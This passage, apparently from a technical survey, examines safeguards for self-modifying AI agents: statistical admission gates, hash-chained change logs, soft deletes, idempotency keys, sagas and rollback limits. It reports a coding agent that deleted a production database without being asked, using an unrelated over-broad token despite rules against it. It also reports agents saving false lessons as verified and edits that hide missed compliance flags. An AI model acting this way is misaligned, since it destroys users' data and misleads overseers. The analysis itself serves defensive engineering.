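The most detailed record of what a gate lets through comes from a simulation with no language model. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) models the compliance check in a lender's credit pipeline. The check works through 23,000 alerts, each about a person whose name has matched an official designation, bad press or a political office. It flags or clears each alert depending on the type of match and how much of a company the person owns. After 70 per cent of the alerts, the regulator reinterprets the rule and the old check starts to flag far too many people, so the agent has to adapt.

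Analysts review every flag, so they find all the false alarms. They audit only 5 per cent of cleared cases, so they miss most of the people the check should have flagged. The billing agent's undercharges create the same imbalance.

Akhtyamov's gate works on stored cases with known answers. Take the n cases in which the error that prompted the proposal is possible. Let b be the number where the new version removes an error and c the number where it adds one. The net improvement g and its variance v are

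g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

and the gate admits the change if

g − 1.96 √v > 0

(correct cases spoiled) / (cases correct before) ≤ 0.005

The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement must be above zero, and the changed version may fail at most one in 200 of the cases that the current version gets right.

One rejected edit shows why both conditions are needed. After the regulator decided that ownership should be calculated along the whole chain of companies, the most common visible error was a false alarm about an officially designated person. The agent proposed to stop treating a designation as grounds for a flag. Among the 4,561 stored cases that should have been cleared, this edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4. That gives g = 283 / 4,561, or 6.2 percentage points. With √v at about 0.36 points, the interval runs from 5.5 to 6.9, so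 the edit passes the improvement test. But of the 6,696 cases the current check got right, the edit would have got 864 (12.9 per cent) wrong, and the tolerance allows only 33. Those 864 cases involved designated people whose holdings were large enough to warrant a flag, and the new version would have cleared them.

An agent guided by visible errors will tend to favor such an edit, because an alarm that is never raised cannot be reported as false. The gate rejected this proposal and 24 others. The last four rejected proposals multiplied the stakes along the chain but set the ownership threshold too high or too low. The gate accepted the next proposal, which also multiplied the stakes and set the threshold correctly. That proposal cut false alarms by 26.3 points but made 21 previously correct cases wrong.

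Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a weaker test, which kept any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest batch of 500 alerts. This version admitted 550 changes, 309 of which increased the true number of errors. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final check missed more than 10 per cent of the people it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs, it missed 79.7 per cent on average, but its false alarms were as low as those of a perfectly updated check, so a manager who tracked only false alarms would not have seen the problem.

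The simulated agent is a fixed rule that errs at random 2 per cent of the time. Its proposals come from a random search through a short list of edits, and the list of replacement checks includes the right one by design. A language model can write any text, and the side effects are harder to foresee. The size of the damage without a gate also depends on the assumption that analysts audit only 5 per cent of cleared cases.

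None of the 144 admitted changes turned out to be harmful, but Akhtyamov calls the audit behind that figure weak by construction. The gate used every second stored case and the audit used the ones in between, with labels from the same rule, so a change that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. The results on later alerts, which neither half contained, are better evidence. There, the gated agent missed no more people than a perfectly updated check did. (The paper also measures how often a pipeline decides without the evidence it needs and maps the design onto EU law, which belong with escalation and regulation.)

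### Wrong answers in the stored cases

A gate tests each proposal against its stored answers, so it enforces an outdated rule as strictly as a current one. When Akhtyamov left the old answers in place after the regulator's change, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. The billing agent would have the same problem if the sales tax rate changed, because last year's correct invoices would all conflict with the new rate.

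Akhtyamov's remedy is to apply the new rule to the stored facts to produce new answers. This saves people from relabelling thousands of cases by hand, but somebody still has to write the new rule as code. If that person makes a mistake, the gate will enforce it, though the mistake will be in a short document with a named author.

The answers can also be wrong from the start. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) studies an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and saves what it learns. When the researchers removed the check against known correct results, the system relied on the agent's own report of whether a script had worked, and in 12 of 24 tasks it saved at least one false lesson as verified. Tayebati and colleagues' scoring service also made errors during development. Its language models marked agents down for using the harness's own read-only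 tools and gave 31 undeserved zeros, until the researchers reworded the scoring instructions.

### Tolerances and thin samples

A tolerance that is too tight can block the right change. In the hardest version of Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate rejected the exactly correct check 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. The cause is the agent's random error rate of 2 per cent. When a random error flips a wrong answer from the old rule, the case comes out right by luck, and the gate protects it. The correct rule turns these lucky cases into errors. Here the old rule was wrong on roughly a fifth of all cases. Random errors corrected 2 per cent of those, which is slightly more than 0.5 per cent of the protected cases and exceeds the tolerance.

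Doubling the tolerance to 1 per cent let the agent recover in all ten runs and admitted no harmful changes. This doesn't show that 1 per cent is safe in general, because the simulation never produced a harmful change small enough to pass at either setting. Akhtyamov suggests scaling the tolerance to the number of cases that a change affects. A real language model would probably need a higher tolerance than the simulated agent, whose random errors fell on the same cases under every version of the check.

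Too few protected cases cause the opposite problem, because a harmful edit can pass undetected. Testing the edit that spoiled 12.9 per cent of correct cases on only two of them, drawn at random, would have had a 1 − 0.871², or 24 per cent, chance of exposing it. For an edit that spoils 1 per cent, two cases give a 2 per cent chance, and it takes 299 to reach 95 per cent. Tayebati and colleagues replay at most two because of the expense and delay, and they don't choose the ones most relevant to the new rule. Their store also contains only sessions in which something failed, and protects the other metrics that scored well in those sessions, so a billing agent's 19,600 correct invoices would never enter it.

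The choice of test cases matters as well as their number. Giampieri gave Cortex three deliberately harmful rules that did load into the agent's context. Cortex kept none of them, but it didn't identify them as harmful either. Its quick first test used only tasks that the agent had been failing, so it couldn't reveal damage, which shows only on tasks that would otherwise succeed. One of the rules broke a task that passed without it, and Cortex still reached no verdict. Here too, caution excluded good changes, as Cortex kept only two of four rules and skills known to be good.

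### Work that can't be replayed

Replaying a session requires restoring the environment to its state when the session originally ran. For the command-line tasks, Tayebati and colleagues would have had to rebuild and rerun the whole environment for every proposal, so they used forward trials throughout. The agents proposed 70 rules on these tasks, and the gate kept all of them. On the airline tasks, many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question, because the replay budget was set in agent turns but the benchmark counted individual messages against it.

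This problem is harder for a billing agent. To replay a refund decision, the company needs a copy of the system in which refunds move no money and the customer's balance and payment history are as they were on the day of the decision. A database snapshot can supply some of this, but the company would have to simulate the bank's response and the customer's next email. For such tasks, it must either build that simulation or accept a rule on weaker evidence, and it might reasonably accept weaker evidence only for rules that don't involve money.

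### Rules that pass one at a time

An agent can end up worse off even if the gate evaluates every rule correctly, because the rules apply at the same time. In one run by Tayebati and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through the everyday-app tasks while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. It scored 0.017 higher than the same model without the harness in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Meanwhile, the text it had to process on each turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal amount.

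The trend has a p-value of 0.02, but it comes from one of five runs with such data, so it could be a fluke. GPT-5.6 Terra accumulated 47 rules on the same tasks and stayed ahead throughout. If the decline is real, the growing number of rules may distract the model from the ones that matter, or rules that are sound on their own may conflict. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

As a safeguard against this, the harness periodically replayed stored cases under the full set of rules, but this check couldn't have detected the decline. The stored cases were all past failures, whereas the loss was spread over the whole stream of tasks. The alarm also required a drop of 0.05 on a single case, and the average loss was much smaller. If the decline came from how the agent searched a crowded rule store during live work, replaying an old session might not have reproduced it either.

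Akhtyamov's tolerance has a related weakness. The gate compares each proposal with the current version, so it stops protecting any case that the current version gets wrong. Twenty changes that each break 0.5 per cent of cases could therefore break nearly 10 per cent of the original cases, with every change inside the limit. The simulation was too short to show this, since no run with the gate admitted more than four changes. A company could catch the accumulated losses by also testing every proposal against a fixed set of cases, including any that the current version gets wrong.

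Another remedy is to remove rules. Cortex takes out one rule or skill at a time, reruns the relevant tasks, and deletes it only if performance doesn't measurably drop without it. In Giampieri's tests, this procedure reached the expected verdict on six of eight items, but on only two of the four he planted to check it. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) acts earlier and rejects an update that adds too many worked examples to the agent's instructions or copies in the answers to test questions. Neither method measures the combined effect of dozens of rules. Tayebati and colleagues set no limit on the number of active rules, and a limit would be easy to try.

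### Changing the harness and leaving the weights alone

In the gate experiments by Tayebati, Wang, Akhtyamov and Giampieri, the agent can change text or settings around the model but not the model's weights. Akhtyamov argues that a regulated company should allow only these changes. Text is easier to compare and restore than weights, and a reviewer can link each edit to a reason and a test, whereas retraining doesn't produce a list of named changes. A company can also edit the text and settings around a commercial model whose weights it can't access.

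*VACE* (2026) describes a system that alternates between retraining the model and revising its harness. A gate keeps any harness revision that raises the average score, but the system carries new weights forward without an equivalent check, even if training has introduced a fault.

Akhtyamov acknowledges that the restriction has a drawback. If the underlying model can't do a task, no instruction will enable it to, and the job goes back to the engineers.

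### What a change record can prove

Akhtyamov's gate records each proposal before anything goes live, so unlike in Hermes, a change can't take effect without a record. Each record includes hashes of the harness before and after the change. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from text, and altering a single character produces a different one. Each record also contains the hash of the previous record, so if somebody later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes that follow no longer match. All 43,814 records from the experiments passed this check.

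The hash chain reveals tampering by anyone who can alter only part of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute every hash, so an auditor should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The log also includes the proposals that the gate refused, which can be more informative than the ones it accepted. For example, if an agent keeps proposing to ignore official designations, its feedback may be encouraging it to do so.

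Even a perfect record doesn't let the company reproduce what the agent did. Most companies rent their models, and the provider may update the model without any change to the customer's harness. The settings that control randomness may drift, or a tool may return different data. In Giampieri's results, the effect of the same rules and skills depended heavily on the model. They raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 66.7 percentage points over a bare harness, but raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6 points, since that model already followed most of the conventions.

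The evidence for a kept rule applies to the model the gate tested, so a company that switches models should test its rules again. Akhtyamov recommends fixing the model version and settings, storing tool responses, and sending the model a constant set of test prompts so that past behaviour can be reproduced. A change in the answers to those prompts would show that the model had changed, even if the provider announced nothing.

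### Symbolic patches in ANNEAL

A company can also limit the changes an agent can propose. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's working knowledge as a set of formal operations, such as booking a hotel or placing an order. Each operation lists its inputs, the preconditions that must hold before it runs, and its effects. When an operation keeps failing, a language model drafts a patch, which can take only three forms: a new precondition, a corrected effect, or an updated format for calling a tool. For example, if a booking system rejects corporate cards on certain dates, the patch adds a check for those dates.

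ANNEAL scores each patch for plausibility, logical consistency, the number of past failures it would have prevented, and risk. Separate rules can block a patch regardless of its score, for example if it would enable a prohibited action. Risky or low-scoring patches go to a person. The rest must pass a canary test of up to eight trial runs in a sandbox, normally with a success rate of at least 80 per cent. ANNEAL stores the steps needed to reverse each patch and automatically withdraws any that perform badly in later use.

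The main comparison covers 27 runs across three systems, nine of them with ANNEAL. In separate stress tests, the researchers injected the same fault repeatedly. After a single patch, ANNEAL never hit the fault again in later tasks, while the other agents still hit it in 72 to 100 per cent of them. Most of those tasks still succeeded because the agents found a way around the fault each time. ANNEAL's overall success rate was practically the same as that of the best other agent. The benefit is that the agent stops failing at the same step, which may matter in a billing system if a failed attempt leaves a transaction half-finished.

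These results provide little evidence about the gate. In the main runs, ANNEAL accepted every patch it considered and never had to reverse one, and switching off the vetoes made no difference to success. Hakim and colleagues tested the controls separately with six tasks that required a change to how the agent authenticates itself when it places an order. ANNEAL referred all six patches to a person and completed none of the tasks. With the controls off, it applied one patch and completed all six tasks. They also tried eight artificial patches, and the system made the expected decision on each. The researchers created all the faults themselves rather than taking any from the logs of a working business.

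The narrow format makes a patch much easier to review than a paragraph of free text, but it also limits what one patch can fix, because a similar operation with differently named fields needs its own patch. Hakim and colleagues found that adding preconditions did no harm to 30 valid tasks in each of three tests. A new precondition can still do harm, however. The late-fee rule that cost the billing company 600 fees would fit the format exactly, as a precondition that a payment must be more than three days late before the fee is charged. That patch would look sensible, and ANNEAL could veto it only if the company had recorded that charging late fees is obligatory.

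## Writes to live databases, and what can be undone

The 600 late fees that the billing agent waived in April are missing from a live database, and testing the agent's rules won't bring them back. An admission gate can reject the next bad rule, but it doesn't control what the agent writes under the rules it already has. Those writes can go wrong in at least five ways:

- Wrong environment: the agent tries to clear test invoices from staging, but its command reaches production.
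- Over-broad credentials: the agent needs to read payment records, but its access token also lets it delete them.
- Stale read: the agent reads a customer's balance at 9:00, the customer pays at 9:02, and at 9:05 the agent sends a reminder for a debt that no longer exists.
- Concurrent writers: two processes update the same balance, and the later write wipes out the earlier one.
- Repeated effect: a charge succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent charges the card again.

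*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) has a similar list, which also includes changes that take only partial effect, such as a refund that reaches the customer's card but not the company's ledger. The paper points out that the service can keep running and look healthy throughout.

Agents that don't modify themselves can make all of these mistakes, but a self-modifying agent can also save a mistake as a rule or script and repeat it until somebody notices.

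### The PocketOS deletion

One well-documented loss involved both the wrong environment and an over-broad credential. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The database was hosted on the cloud platform Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

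By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds an application's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` call to Railway's API, which carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

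The volume held the production database. Railway kept backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

He wrote all this before the data came back. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. 6abc reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirms this. The incident therefore caused an outage and a lot of emergency work, but the company did not permanently lose three months of records.

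The two accounts conflict over the backups. Crane says they were gone, and quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the call made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. The recovery suggests a copy survived. But PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

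They also disagree about tokens. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and, optionally, a single environment. He concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have protected production, but might still have let the agent delete anything in staging.

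It's less clear why the agent picked a production volume. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. But the call identified the volume by an ID, so the shared name can't be the full explanation. When Crane asked the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the call, because a language model asked about an earlier action produces a plausible explanation after the fact.

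The agent also quoted rules against destructive commands, which Crane says match Cursor's standard instructions and the project's own. If so, the rules were in place and didn't stop it. In a December 2025 case he cites, another Cursor agent deleted files and terminated running processes after the user had told it not to run anything.

Neither Crane nor Railway reports that the agent made lasting changes to its own rules, memory or tools. The PocketOS incident involved an ordinary agent with too much access. A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake and then save the token and the command as a script to reuse at the next credential mismatch.

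### The 48-hour soft delete

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the API didn't. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes a volume lost through the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. The call would have had the same effect from a person, a script or an agent.

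On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. This is a soft delete, in which the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while. The delay would have turned the PocketOS loss into a short outage, but it helps less against a saved rule that nobody checks until the end of the month.

A soft delete can also confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on the same forum, meirelon describes deleting a volume, still seeing it in the list, and repeating the command because it seemed to have failed. The repeat did no harm because deleting a volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once. A self-modifying agent that misread the list in the same way might record that the normal command doesn't work and save a more drastic workaround.

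### A retry script that charges customers twice

Repeating a charge can bill a customer twice. Suppose that 1 per cent of the billing company's 20,000 monthly charges go through but time out before the payment service confirms them. The agent sees 200 timeouts and saves a script that repeats any charge that times out. The next month, the script repeats 200 charges that had already succeeded, so the company bills 200 invoices twice. This happens every month until somebody removes the script, affecting 1,200 invoices in half a year. If the script keeps trying until it gets an answer, about two of the 200 repeats will also time out after succeeding, and those two customers will pay three times.

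The script works well by the agent's own measures, since the unresolved timeouts disappear from the log and every invoice ends with a confirmed payment. An admission gate could easily accept it, because the gate has to replay charges against a simulated payment service. If the simulated service always responds promptly, or treats every timeout as a failed charge, the replay will show nothing wrong. The gate can catch the problem only if the simulation includes charges that succeed and then time out.

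An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Repeating a card charge bills the customer again, but an idempotency key can prevent this. The caller attaches the key to the charge, and the payment service stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the card again.

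*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) proposes deriving the idempotency key from an identifier for the agent's task, so that replaying the task doesn't repeat its effects. For billing, the invoice number would be safer, because the agent might retry the charge the next day as a new task. A script that generates a new key for each attempt has no protection against duplicate charges. The company should therefore generate the key inside the payment tool, where the agent can't edit the code, and have the tool reject any charge without one.

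### Stale reads and concurrent writers

A customer owes $100. One process reads that balance to record a $60 payment, and another reads it to apply a $20 credit. The first writes $40. The second still has the old balance of $100, so it writes $80. The correct balance is $20, but the second write has erased the customer's payment.

A database can lock a row while a transaction uses it, which prevents other transactions from changing a balance after an agent reads it and before the agent updates it. But the agent may take several minutes between those steps, which is a long time to lock a row in a busy table. A conditional write suits an agent better. If the agent reads a balance of $100 and wants to change it to $80, the database makes the change only if the balance is still $100. Otherwise, the agent has to read the balance again.

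Mraz and colleagues want the software that coordinates several agents to look for such conflicts itself. They define a task's footprint as everything the task reads and writes, including files, database rows, tool results and the agent's own context. With R for what a task reads and W for what it writes, tasks i and j conflict if

Wᵢ ∩ (Rⱼ ∪ Wⱼ) ≠ ∅ or Wⱼ ∩ (Rᵢ ∪ Wᵢ) ≠ ∅

The software would put conflicting tasks in a safe order and run the others in parallel.

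To measure what happens without such tracking, the researchers gave four coding tasks to teams of agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to remove an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. The agents succeeded when they did the subtasks one at a time. When they worked in parallel, in the order that the plan required, they took about 40 per cent less time but read stale data and overwrote changes, and the result was wrong. The researchers then showed the planner its failed plan so that it could add the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the subtasks one at a time.

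This is evidence that tracking conflicts would be useful, but Mraz and colleagues haven't built the tracker. In the experiment, a planner found the missing dependencies after a failure, whereas a tracker would have to find them before the agents published their changes. Tracking also can't fix a bad plan. On two of the four tasks, the planners misjudged the problem, and no ordering of the work helped. All four tasks involved code, which is easy to restore with version control, and the researchers acknowledge that most kinds of work have nothing comparable.

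For a self-modifying agent, the footprint could include the saved rules the agent read during each task. That would provide the missing link between each waived late fee and the rule behind it.

### Which actions have an undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by how far a later action can undo them:

- No effect: reading an invoice changes nothing, so there's nothing to undo.
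- Reversible: an exact inverse exists. The agent can add a tag to an invoice and take it off again.
- Compensable: there's no exact inverse, but a second action makes the outcome acceptable. The company can refund a wrong charge, although both entries stay on the customer's statement.
- Irreversible: no second action helps, or it would cost too much. Deleting the only copy of a database is the obvious example.

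(They call actions in the "no effect" class idempotent, which is confusing. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent in the usual sense, but it does change the database.)

Zhai and colleagues argue that only better tools, not better models, can make a completed action easier to undo. For example, Railway's soft delete let users reverse the deletion of a volume for 48 hours, without a change to any agent.

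They also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that have no effect or are reversible:

ρ = (tools with no effect + reversible tools) / (all tools)

They conclude from this that, on average, at least a share 1 − ρ of the agent's steps will be hard or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. A billing agent with nine harmless tools and one that charges cards has a ρ of 0.9, but it charges 20,000 cards a month.

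The experiments concern users who change their minds halfway through a task. The method returns to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for what followed, and then continues. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as starting over, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and already labelled by class. A company would have to work out those labels itself, and compensating actions such as refunds can fail.

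It's also possible to look for an undo before the action runs. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person write down which tool reverses which, and how completely. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

In the version they tested, POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. (A company could also send such actions to a person for approval.)

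The tests covered six models in three areas of customer service, and average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented, so some of the lower scores may have come with extra safety. The drawback is still serious for a billing agent, whose job is to charge cards. A rule that blocks every action without a nearly perfect undo would block most of its useful work.

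### Sagas and compensating actions

Since so much of billing is compensable, the company needs an orderly way to compensate. Database researchers have had one since 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga. A saga splits a long job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating action, C. If the job fails after step k, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

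T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

To move a customer to a new plan, for example, the billing agent might cancel the old subscription, charge the card, and issue an invoice. If it can't issue the invoice, it refunds the charge and then restores the subscription. Unlike a single database transaction, a saga makes each step visible immediately. The customer may see the charge before the refund, and another process may act on the cancelled subscription before the agent restores it.

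A programmer who writes a saga normally knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by logging every tool call and building the reverse sequence from the log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary. Failing that, it looks for another tool that could do the job, and as a last resort it compensates for everything the agent has done so far. Developers can specify which tool reverses which. If they don't, RAC uses a language model to work it out.

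On customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC raised the success rate of an ordinary agent from 82 to 97 per cent for an airline, from 90 to 100 per cent for a retailer, and from 45 to 99 per cent for a telecoms company. Handing the case to a person also counted as a success if the agent left no side effects behind. SagaLLM, which plans its sagas in advance, scored about as well, but almost all its successes in telecoms were handovers. It completed only 2 per cent of the telecoms cases itself, compared with 99 per cent for RAC.

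RAC did less well on harder rollbacks. In one test, an agent must book three flights, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the other two. The agent with RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, it failed all three, as did every other system tested. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated, or invented facts. RAC also logged 15 compensating actions on this task, although each run needed only two. Three runs per task is very few, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether RAC succeeded three times or once on another task.

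RAC wouldn't reliably fix the duplicate charges. Its usual first response to a timeout is to retry, so without an idempotency key it could itself charge the card twice. It responds to errors, so it would miss a duplicate charge that returns a normal confirmation unless somebody had written a check for it. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This is risky for an agent that writes its own scripts, because nobody may have specified how to reverse what a new script does.

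### Undoing changes that make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use a measure of the whole system's health instead of waiting for a tool to report an error. STRATUS is a group of agents that find and repair failures in cloud systems. It calculates the severity μ of a state s as a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service agreements + w₃ · unhealthy machines

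A total outage counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and keeps the result if

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

All this depends on being able to restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with safer ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Kubernetes, the software that runs many cloud systems, makes undoing changes easier. Engineers describe the state they want and Kubernetes brings it about, so STRATUS can undo a change by requesting the old state again. A payment or a sent email can't be undone this way, and Chen and colleagues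 concede that some external effects would need more elaborate compensation.

On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are now old models. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, and it identified only one production study of agent applications.

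STRATUS guarantees that severity never ends up higher than it started, but it can rise during a repair. In another of the paper's examples, it goes from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. STRATUS locks out other agents during the repair, so they see only the 12 and the 9, but customers would experience the 18. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so if an engineer changes the same settings during the repair, an undo could discard the engineer's work.

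The severity formula is a bigger problem for billing, because two hundred duplicate charges would trigger no alerts and make no machine unhealthy. STRATUS would therefore keep the change that produced them. The billing company could add its own term to the formula, such as the number of invoices with more than one successful charge.

### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved state that software can return to later. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and found that they differ mainly in how much they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the agent's progress, such as its messages, results and pending steps. Hermes and the coding agent Cline save project files. E2B saves an entire virtual machine, including the programs running in it.

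Rolling back to any of these checkpoints restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't undo its changes to outside systems. If the billing agent charges a card and then returns to a LangGraph checkpoint from before the charge, LangGraph reruns the later steps, including the tool calls, and the card is charged again. CrewAI avoids some of this repetition by skipping tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. By default, though, it saves only when a task finishes, so a charge made partway through a task could still happen twice.

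A checkpoint can also restore only part of an agent. Cline lets users restore old files while keeping the current task history, which may then include a passed test for code that is no longer there. Hermes restores the files and the latest turn of the conversation, and by default it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

Wu and colleagues replayed 347 benchmark tasks on LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, and found that recovery failures were common across these designs. They also cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed something an agent did. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who answered, but it suggests that companies need rollback in practice.

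Ordinary database backups have the same limitation. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newer customers had no accounts in the database. They still existed in Stripe, the payment service, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

### The double rollback problem

Suppose the billing company discovers the duplicate charges after six months. By then, the agent has a rule in its instruction file that says to repeat any payment request that times out, and a script that it wrote from that rule. There are 1,200 duplicate charges. Each of the obvious repairs leaves something behind:

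| Repair | Duplicate charges | Saved rule | Script made from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | remain | gone | still runs |
| Restore the agent's state from six months ago | remain | gone | gone, if the backup covers scripts |
| Restore the database | gone from the database, but not from customers' cards | remains | still runs |

Restoring the database to remove 200 duplicates could do more damage than the original fault. If staff restore a copy from just before this month's billing run, all 20,000 invoices will look unpaid, although the company has already charged the cards. The agent will then charge them again, creating 20,000 duplicates unless the payment service can recognise the repeated charges.

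If the company restores only the agent, an agent that learns from records can relearn a mistake from them. If the company deletes the late-fee rule but leaves the 600 waivers in the database, the agent will find the same apparent policy at its next monthly review and may save the same rule. The old copy would also lack everything useful the agent had learned in the six months since.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in an experiment with agents that return their environment to an earlier state but keep their notes on what went wrong. In one task, an agent needed a cloth but had picked up a hand towel. The rollback correctly restored the moment before it took the towel, but its saved notes discouraged it from choosing the cloth, so it went straight back to the towel.

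*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes another method, which traces the consequences of a faulty memory through a graph linking each memory to the claims, plans and actions that may have relied on it. The system leaves any that have independent support unchanged, plans a repair for the others, and reruns only the affected work. It keeps the faulty memory for auditors but stops the agent from using it. But somebody has to identify the faulty memory first, and the method can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent. Rerunning a tool safely also requires either a system that staff can reset or a compensating action.

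A graph like this could find the retry script, provided the agent had recorded which rule the script came from. Searching for the rule's wording might not find the script, which may not mention the rule. Ding and colleagues list deletion propagation among the properties a persistent agent should preserve, meaning that deleting a record also removes what the agent derived from it. They note that nothing in current agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in derived form.

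The billing company's staff should first stop the agent from making payments, then disable the rule and every script that came from it, and only then list the duplicate charges and refund them, with an idempotency key on each refund. If the retry script is still active and also handles refunds, it will refund about 12 of the 1,200 customers twice at the same 1 per cent timeout rate. Staff also need to label the duplicates and the refunds as corrections. Otherwise, the agent will find 1,200 refunds on record at its next review and may conclude that refunding is normal policy.

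A company can avoid some of this work by separating proposals from actions. *MMLA* (2026), which describes a design for agents that update themselves, recommends that a new version only propose actions in a sandbox, while an independently governed program decides which ones take effect. The billing agent's retry script could run this way for its first month. It would list 200 charges to repeat, and staff could check them against the payment service's records to avoid charging anyone twice.

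## Agents inside the build and deployment pipeline

A faulty retry script does damage as soon as it runs because it charges cards directly. The billing agent can also reach production more slowly, by opening a pull request that somebody merges and the CI/CD pipeline releases. This route has more checks than a direct write, but several of them are defined in files in the repository that the agent edits.

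### From pull request to monitoring

The table lists the most that an agent could do at each step if the company gave it a part there.

| Step | Can read | Can write | Can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | code, tests, instruction files, reported issues | a branch | a build |
| Build and test | the proposed code, error messages | build output | tests and any script they call |
| Approval | the proposed change and its comments | review comments | a merge, if its approval counts |
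| Release | live configuration | servers, databases, settings | a deployment |
| Monitoring | logs, alerts, complaints | incident notes, new pull requests | a restart or a rollback |

GitHub, where many companies keep their code, sets much narrower limits on its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can push only to a new branch of its own or to the branch of a pull request in which somebody has mentioned it. A branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version until somebody merges it. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent has no access to other repositories. GitHub says the agent tries out its changes in a temporary environment, where it can run tests. A firewall restricts its internet access there, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

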